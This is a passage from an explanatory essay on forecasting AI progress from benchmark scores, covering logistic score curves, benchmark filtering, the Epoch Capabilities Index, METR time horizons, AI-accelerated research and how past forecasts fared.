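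Test designers often describe the link between ability and score with a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

*σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))*

Here x is the test-taker's ability minus the test's difficulty, so a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty (x = 0) scores 50%. As x rises from −4 to 0 in four equal steps, the score goes from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%. Someone who extended the rise from 2% to 5% in a straight line would expect a score of 14% at x = 0 instead of 50%.

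A score of exactly zero is even less informative. A model that fails all 50 questions on a test may have a true success rate as high as 6%, less than three steps below 50%, or it may have a rate of one in a million, nearly 14 steps below.

A model can score near the top of the range on one version of a task and near the bottom on another. Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy card game. At the basic difficulty, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games within six months, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. At the highest difficulty, Astra won 17%, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and the other models won almost none. Testing only at the highest difficulty would have missed most of the improvement.

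A score near zero won't necessarily rise soon. The curve describes how a score changes if ability grows, and on some tasks ability doesn't grow, as the formatting failures in *LatentMD* showed.

### The argument over sudden abilities

Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models had seemed to improve suddenly in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Small models did no better than guessing, but scores rose sharply beyond a certain size. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that such abilities could not be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. If that was right, a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

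*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in response that the scoring rule often creates the jump. For example, a model might get a point for a sum with a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. If its accuracy per digit rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, and errors are independent, its score rises from under 1% to 11% to 60%. Counting the correct digits in the same answers would show steady improvement.

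Later work supported parts of both positions. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Owen used the computing power spent on training models to predict their overall performance on a large collection of tasks, but couldn't predict their performance on individual tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt found that apparent jumps gradually disappear as models are trained on the kind of task in the test, so some of what looked like a new ability came from that training.

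Whatever causes the jump, it matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. But a tester who records partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, is more likely to predict it.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Many benchmark designers also lower early scores on purpose, by trying candidate questions on leading models and discarding the ones the models get right. They do this because a test that current models already pass is no use for comparing later ones. "Humanity's Last Exam" describes this filtering and acknowledges that it partly explains the low scores at launch.

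Suppose designers start with 1,000 questions. A model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 easier questions correctly and a 10% chance of answering each of 500 harder ones correctly, so its expected score on the whole set is 50%. The designers run the model once and keep only the questions it gets wrong, which will be about 50 of the easier ones and 450 of the harder ones. The model has therefore scored zero on the finished benchmark. If they run it again, it will correctly answer about 45 of the remaining easier questions and 45 of the harder ones, for a score of 18%, although the model hasn't changed.

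This is regression to the mean. When people select questions for an extreme result, some get in through bad luck that doesn't repeat. Requiring three failures in a row would remove most of these questions, and the model would score about 10% on a new run.

Filtering also favors models that weren't used to filter the questions. In the example, another model with the same overall ability, but with strengths unrelated to the first model's, would score 50% on the 500 questions kept after the first model failed them once. Real models share many strengths, so the score would probably fall between 18% and 50%. A reader could easily mistake the difference between the two models' scores for progress.

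The launch score on a filtered benchmark therefore understates what models can do in the field as a whole, and the first rise in scores after launch overstates how much they have improved. Comparisons among later models are more reliable, because the designers didn't use any of them to choose the questions.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Each benchmark separates models only over a limited range of ability, so tracking progress over several years requires many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine 38 benchmarks using one formula:

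*score = σ(α(C − D))*

The score is the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly, and σ is the logistic curve. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope α describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. It is large when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard and small when they range from easy to very hard. A model has the same C on every benchmark, and a benchmark has the same D and α for every model.

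Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues infer them from the scores. An invented example with three models and two tests shows how this works. It assumes that α is 1 for both tests and that Test 1 has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Score on Test 1 | Score on Test 2 | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27% | not tested | −1 |
| Q | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| R | not tested | 50% | 3 |

The scores on Test 1 place P one unit below the test's difficulty and Q one unit above it. Q scores 12% on Test 2, which means that Test 2 is two units above Q's level, so its difficulty is 3. R scores 50% on Test 2, so R's capability is also 3. R is therefore four units above P, although they never took the same test. The formula also predicts that P would score 2% on Test 2 and R would score 95% on Test 1.

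Ho and colleagues fit 1,324 scores from 179 models at once, covering only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method depends on overlap between benchmarks, so they left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both by giving one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains about 81% of the variation on average. Some of its prediction errors are systematic. For example, several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests the use of images. A single number can't represent such differences between skills, and it will be least reliable for a specialist task that depends on an unusual mix of them.

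The index also has a floor effect. Almost every model scores near zero on the newest and hardest benchmarks, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are. If so, the method makes success on them look further away than it is.

### Extending the line

On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. If that trend continued, the frontier would reach about 4.4 by October 2028.

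The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so one unit on that scale is about 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 index points a year.

This conversion allows a rough check of the projection. Starting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, growth of 13 points a year would have brought the frontier to about 166 by 23 October 2026 (163 to 169 using the ends of the 95% interval). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the top score in Epoch AI's summary that day, at 169. The central projection was about three points too low, or a little under three months of progress. Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in, so a difference of a point or so means little.

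A newer trend from Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, treats reasoning models separately. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. The top score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The latest record in that data was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 in June. By late August the trend line had reached 165 and no model had beaten Fable 5, which could have looked like a slowdown. On 22 October the line was at 167.2, with a 90% range of 163.7 to 173.1 for the next record, so the actual record of 169 was slightly above the line.

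The index also shows roughly how quickly a very hard benchmark can become easy. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026 and that Fable 5 scored 88%. The two models are 12.5 index points apart. On a logistic curve through 10% and 88% at that distance, a year's progress of 14 index points would raise a score of 2% to about 70%.

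Part of the gain probably comes from Epoch AI's correction of faulty problems in June. If Opus 4.5 had lost 42% of its right answers to the faults, its corrected score would be about 17%, and a year's progress would raise a score of 2% to about 50%. Two scores are too few to show whether the curve has this shape. Even so, a benchmark with a narrow range of difficulty can clearly go from almost no successes to mostly successes within about a year.

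### When the slope changes

The trend has changed speed at least once. Ho and colleagues repeated their projection using only data from before September 2024, and it slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that advanced the frontier that year was a reasoning model. They chose that cutoff because it was close to a worst case, so the small error is somewhat reassuring.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve, including straight lines, exponentials and curves that shoot up to infinity. The researchers fitted each curve to early data, used it to predict later results, then added one more data point and repeated this. On three of four measures of capability, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating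 curves did nearly as well, so the results don't settle how fast progress will be.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on this kind of setup. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can reward models for correct ones. Forecasters who apply the faster rate to legal advice or experimental design assume that progress in those fields sped up too.

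The cause of the acceleration is also less certain than the two lines suggest. Ho and colleagues used a program to search for the date of the change, and it chose April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Progress after that date was 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the twofold increase they required to count as a detection. In simulated data with no acceleration, the program falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

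### From a release date to a benchmark score

People who plan around AI usually want to know how models will do on a particular kind of task, which an index doesn't directly show. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores and chose one with two steps. They first fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two answers, to predict a future model's rating. They then used a logistic curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score.

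The extra step helps because many more models have a rating than have a score on any given benchmark. In a backtest, which checks a method on past data using only what was known at the time, the two-step forecasts had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 points for forecasts that went straight from date to score. Replacing the rating with a combined score from other benchmarks cut the error to 8.2 points, but those scores weren't available for enough frontier models. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence of how well the method works over longer periods.

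Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for January 2026 under low and high elicitation. They assumed their own simple scaffold for the low-elicitation forecasts and also used the best results on public leaderboards for the high-elicitation ones.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 55% | 66% |
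| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert baseline = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The 87% projection turned out somewhat too high. *The November Revolution*, a chapter of a self-published book, puts the best SWE-Bench Verified scores at nearly 80% in late November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 80.8%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their projection to be too low, because their method didn't account for the extra computing that reasoning models use.

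This may be because their curve runs all the way to 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that errors in a benchmark limit the highest score a model can get, so a curve that ignores this limit will be too optimistic near the top. The gap between 80% and 87% is also small in terms of ability, at about half a unit on the logit scale.

The 54% forecast is harder to check because it applies only to models running in Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold. They expected the best systems to reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified around March 2026, and models in the simple scaffold to reach it in January 2028. They therefore expected good elicitation to be worth almost two years of model progress.

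Their forecasts had wide ranges. They expected models to match the expert baseline on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Predicting from correct answers to easy questions

These projections need benchmarks on which models get some questions right and others wrong. Many older ones no longer qualify. Akhtar and colleagues found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether the way a model solves easy questions reveals how well it would do on harder ones.

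The researchers used models from one half-year as references and predicted the ability of models released in the next. They counted a question as easy if the three best reference models all answered it correctly, and used the remaining questions to measure each new model's actual ability. They could base their predictions only on transcripts of correct answers to the easy questions. A transcript is a full record of the model's reasoning, tool use and messages.

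The best method estimated a new model's ability by comparing it with reference models of known ability. A language model compared transcripts from the new model and a reference model and judged which showed more ability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that did not use transcripts.

This fivefold improvement is over a weak baseline, which assigns every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models and so ignores progress. A baseline that added a typical half-year's improvement would have been harder to beat. The researchers' statistical test showed a clear benefit from the transcripts in coding and cybersecurity, but not in science or mathematics.

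The method failed badly on mathematics in early 2025, when it used models from late 2024 as references. Its average squared error was 0.24 for three new models without reasoning training and 6.20 for five new reasoning models. It placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, an error of 2.5 units could mean predicting a score of 12% for a model that would get 62%.

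The reasoning models' new training may have changed how a solution's appearance relates to the ability behind it. This is a more likely cause of the error than the models being much better than anything the method had seen, because in the main tests on later models, the error didn't grow as new models moved further ahead of the best reference. Removing the reasoning text cut the error to 3.37, but that reduction could be due to chance, so the long reasoning itself was probably only part of the problem.

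Other projections can fail the same way because they also rely on a relationship found in past models, such as the one between release date and index score. A new training method can change that relationship before anyone has the data to notice. In 2024, such a change made projections of general capability too low. A method that raised scores on tests with checkable answers but did little for other work would make projections for that work too high.

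### Whether a point means the same everywhere

Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, objects to most calculations with benchmark scores because the scores lack natural units. The designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of a benchmark's scale and compresses others. A rise of 20 percentage points on FrontierMath's 300 original problems might reflect a broad improvement in mathematics, or one new skill that solved 60 similar problems. Lizka doubts that combining benchmarks fixes this, since they may share the same biases, and twenty benchmarks with the same trend might amount to only three independent pieces of evidence.

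Some algebra shows that the objection also applies to the capability index. Let K = e^C and H = e^D. Then:

*σ(α(C − D)) = K^α / (K^α + H^α)*

The two sides predict the same score for every model on every benchmark. But if C rises by a steady 0.55 a year, K grows by 73% a year. The same results fit both steady progress and exponential growth, and no benchmark score can show which description is right. Epoch AI calls the index linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This property follows from the choice of curve, and nobody has measured it.

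The objection weakens the comparison between 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. The record-setting models without reasoning run from about 126 to 138 on the index, and the reasoning models from about 137 to 162. The two groups barely overlap, so comparing their rates means treating a point near the top as the same amount of progress as a point near the bottom. A sharp break in the trend would still appear after any smooth change of scale, because the change would stretch the scale by the same amount just before and just after the break. But with only 23 record-setting models, it's hard to tell a sharp break from a gradual bend.

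Rankings and time lags between models don't depend on the size of a point on the index. On a version of the index for cybersecurity, Epoch AI found that the best model with downloadable weights was about level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. This would be true on any scale that kept the models in the same order. Lizka accepts using rankings and lags, along with tracking whether models have reached specific milestones.

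Lizka also rejects extending trend lines, but that seems too strict. Ho and colleagues' formula can turn a projected index value into a predicted benchmark score, which a later test can check. The prediction is the same whether the forecaster extends a straight line in C or the matching exponential in K. It depends on the pattern continuing, and there is a real risk that it won't, but it doesn't require an index point to represent a fixed amount of ability.

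Gringras and Salahshoor's audit could avoid the problem of units in a similar way. It converts a median gap of 10.45 points into ten months using an average rate of progress, which assumes that a point means the same thing across the scale. For each paper, they could instead count the months since a frontier model first matched the tested model's score.

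## Projecting with the length of tasks that models complete

Most people can understand an hour of work more easily than a point on the capability index. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced a measure based on working time, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

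### From human times to a horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes people. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to just under 30 hours. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to finish the tasks as fast as they can. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used a value supplied by an expert instead.

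Models then attempt the same tasks inside a scaffold, usually six to eight times each. For every model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

*chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))*

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

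The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its β was about 0.6. Both horizons describe the same results, and a headline could report either.

### What a horizon doesn't mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Stringing short tasks together doesn't make a longer task. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once.

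An 8-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day of somebody's job either. The people METR timed were new to each task, so their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the project might finish much sooner. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

The 50% success rate that defines a horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's first suite. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, so a second attempt at a failed task often won't help.

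### Three estimates of the growth rate

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates show faster doubling, and the table shows that the doubling time depends heavily on the period chosen.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| First paper, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days |
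| | 2023 onward | 131 days |
| | 2024 onward | 89 days |
| METR's update, November 2026 | Extended to GPT-6 Astra and its contemporaries | about 3.6 months |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This changed both the individual horizons and the growth rate, which under the old suite had been a doubling every 165 days since 2023. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The ratio between the same two models' horizons therefore rose from 16 to 59. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

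However, the old suite had already shown some acceleration. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer record in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two suites aren't independent replications because they share 155 tasks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

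By May 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too short to measure the latest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks to the suite and a few that call for judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the update's doubling time of 3.6 months and adds that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

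### A year of growth from two hours

To project a horizon, a forecaster multiplies it by 2^(months ahead / doubling time). Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours today.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 4 months | 16 hours | 128 hours |
| 3.6 months | 20 hours | 203 hours |

After one year, the fastest projection is about three times the slowest. After two years it is more than nine times as high.

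Something like this happened to anyone who relied on the first paper's trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes on the suite then in use. GPT-6 Astra appeared on benchmarks about 19 months later. With a doubling every seven months, the longest horizon would have reached about 6 hours by then. If "a working week" means a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, the projection was too low by a factor of six or seven. The new suite's estimated times could easily be off by a factor of two, but that wouldn't account for the whole difference.

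Doubling every 3.6 months would have given about 36 hours, but METR calculated that rate after seeing the newer models, so this isn't a successful prediction. The first estimate was too low because fitting one line to six years of models averaged slow early growth with faster recent growth, and the recent growth turned out to be the better guide.

A projection also fell short for tasks that models must answer without first writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra's time horizon on such tasks is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes, though the figure is rough because Astra can do nearly everything in the test suite. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to project that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

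### How much weight the hours can bear

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR measured human completion times for just five of those. In January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons under other reasonable assumptions. He focused mainly on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and so was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

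| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Fix an error in how METR fitted the curves | Up to 20% lower for recent models |
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Use only tasks that METR keeps private | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6, very uncertain |

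METR has made the first change, and the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes it. Most of the other changes would also lower the results, though Barry notes that the results would generally stay within METR's wide intervals.

When a logistic curve is fitted to a model's results, failures on very short tasks can lengthen the model's estimated horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on those tasks, so the failures flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. There are no tasks beyond 30 hours to counter this shift. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better.

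The 40% drop on private tasks comes almost entirely from a few public machine-learning problems. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because of regression to the mean, as described earlier.

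The horizons may also be too short, because METR averages only successful human attempts and leaves out people who gave up or got the task wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

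The doubling time is much steadier and changes by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, so the ratio between any two horizons stays the same. An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel out. There could be such an error if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data. Unless there is one, the trend deserves more confidence than any single point on it.

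### A tenfold jump can be large or small

Using a doubling time assumes that every doubling of task length is equal. UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested whether this assumption is reasonable. They used METR's set of 228 tasks and 26 models.

To fit its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the line bend, provided it never went down. In their main version, each task also has its own difficulty, which depends on the human time, the task's family and a random term. The fitted line is close to straight over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder for a model than one that takes two or three minutes.

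Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Between 3 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in ability greatly increases the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time. Several models from the GPT-4 era have horizons in that range, so their exact values mean little.

To check that the bend was real, the re-analysis split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of its method beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference could be due to chance. For the strongest models, the bent and straight lines give almost the same curve, so the re-analysis hardly changes the horizons of recent models.

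The re-analysis also confirms that repeated runs aren't independent. When one model attempted the same task several times, the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of each model's ability without converting them to human time, the plot almost exactly matched METR's chart after rescaling. METR's published figures therefore seem to track ability on these tasks well, even where the minutes on the axis are misleading. The flat stretch is a measured example of the problem Lizka raised about units. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) finds that problem in every measure of AI capability.

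Projections also depend on how difficulty rises with task length. Nobody knows whether it keeps rising in a straight line for tasks that take weeks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect that. If difficulty levelled off again over some range of lengths, time horizons would rise sharply with little change in ability, while a steep increase in difficulty would make progress appear to stall.

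### Other kinds of expert work

In July 2025, METR's Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng compared horizons across domains. METR reports that the horizons differed greatly but followed similar exponential trends, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A horizon measured on software therefore can't establish the horizon for, say, legal research, although the software trend may give some idea of its growth rate.

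The method works badly in some fields. For video understanding, METR found only a weak link between how long a task takes people and how often models succeed. Mertens and colleagues found in April 2026 that human time was also a poor predictor of model success across a broad range of labor-market tasks. If a two-hour task isn't reliably harder for a model than a ten-minute one, a forecaster learns little from the 50% point about what the model can do.

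Mathematics looks more promising. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. A second statistical model, in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time humans take, produced a similar ranking of the AI models and time horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and the mix of problems, and they apply only to that benchmark.

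Ordinary work inside AI companies is the most direct test of whether the trend carries over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how well coding agents do tasks from the company's own researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of the tasks that take people two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models.

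Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts such data into horizons at 80% success of about 9 minutes at Google and 12 to 16 minutes at OpenAI, depending on an adjustment. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied.

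A model can have an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and still finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks if its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If β is 0.6, as it was for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, a model that completes 46% of tasks lasting just under three hours has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. So OpenAI's agents don't seem unusually unreliable for their level, though that level is much lower than on METR's tasks.

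The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam's comparison figures are converted from scores on the capability index, not measured by METR. With the same slope, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, which would still be 15 to 20 times OpenAI's internal figure. The direction of the gap is no surprise, since METR had warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work. The slow growth between June and October is a bigger problem for extending the software trend to other work, though four months of data from one company can't settle whether the trend extends.

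### Whether to extend the line

The case for extrapolation is that the trend has lasted since 2019 and shows no sign of slowing. In its first paper, METR compared several curves and found that an exponential fit far better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. But growth has since sped up, so the record looks more like a slow exponential followed by a faster one. Anyone extending the trend has to decide which rate to use.

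*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, gives a reason to expect the slower rate to return. It estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and links the difference to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. A company can increase this training tenfold without buying more chips when it takes 1% of the company's computing power, but can at most double it once it takes half. The analysis therefore forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure, a doubling time of 3.6 months, is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

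The main reason to expect faster growth is that AI now does part of the research that improves AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to Anthropic's internal data. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the central figure of 1.9, which comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 for the broader estimate. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the acceleration, but readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lizka's objection about units also applies to the 1.9 figure.

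Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of overall progress would require. Capability depends on both better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms improved faster, they must have done so by more than a factor of two, and Cotra uses two to three. Algorithms in turn come from researchers' labor and from computing power for experiments. A simple economic model gives the two equal weight:

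*rate of progress ∝ √(labor × computing power for experiments)*

If computing power stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises this to about ten times because easy ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of around twelve times. If better models then speed up research further, the growth could become self-reinforcing, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

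Under the same formula, multiplying labor by 100 speeds up progress only tenfold if computing power stays fixed. The real speedup could be smaller, because the formula lets labor substitute for experiments indefinitely. In practice a team might lack the chips to test all its good ideas, and faster thinking would then add little. OpenAI's September 2026 report, also titled *Research acceleration*, describes many potential bottlenecks in AI research and predicts that overall progress will lag behind the growth in code and experiments.

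For the next year, the recent rate is a better starting point for checkable software tasks than the older rate of doubling every seven months, because it has held through 2026 and the predicted slowdown hasn't appeared. The uncertainty is still large, since a year of growth from 40 hours leads to about three working weeks at the old rate and ten at the new one. Testing the higher figure would be slow and expensive, because METR typically has about four people attempt each task, and a single ten-week task would therefore take 40 weeks of paid work.

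## How forecasts based on earlier results turned out

By late 2026, more than a hundred dated predictions about AI could be checked. The forecasters had seen the early scores, so their errors show whether those scores led them to expect too little. Most forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, and those for mathematics were far too low. But people who followed AI closely made fairly accurate forecasts over a single year, and a well-known scenario of very fast progress predicted more than had happened.

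### What people expected before 2025

In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

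| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the IMO by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

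Forecasts on an older set of questions were less one-sided. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored 69 forecasts from a series that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, and Prieto found no bias across the whole set. Some of the questions have little bearing on AI, though, such as those on supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations.

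The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the month OpenAI announced a score of 24% for o3 on FrontierMath, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked in a survey when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd gives their median answer as about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem.

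### One year ahead

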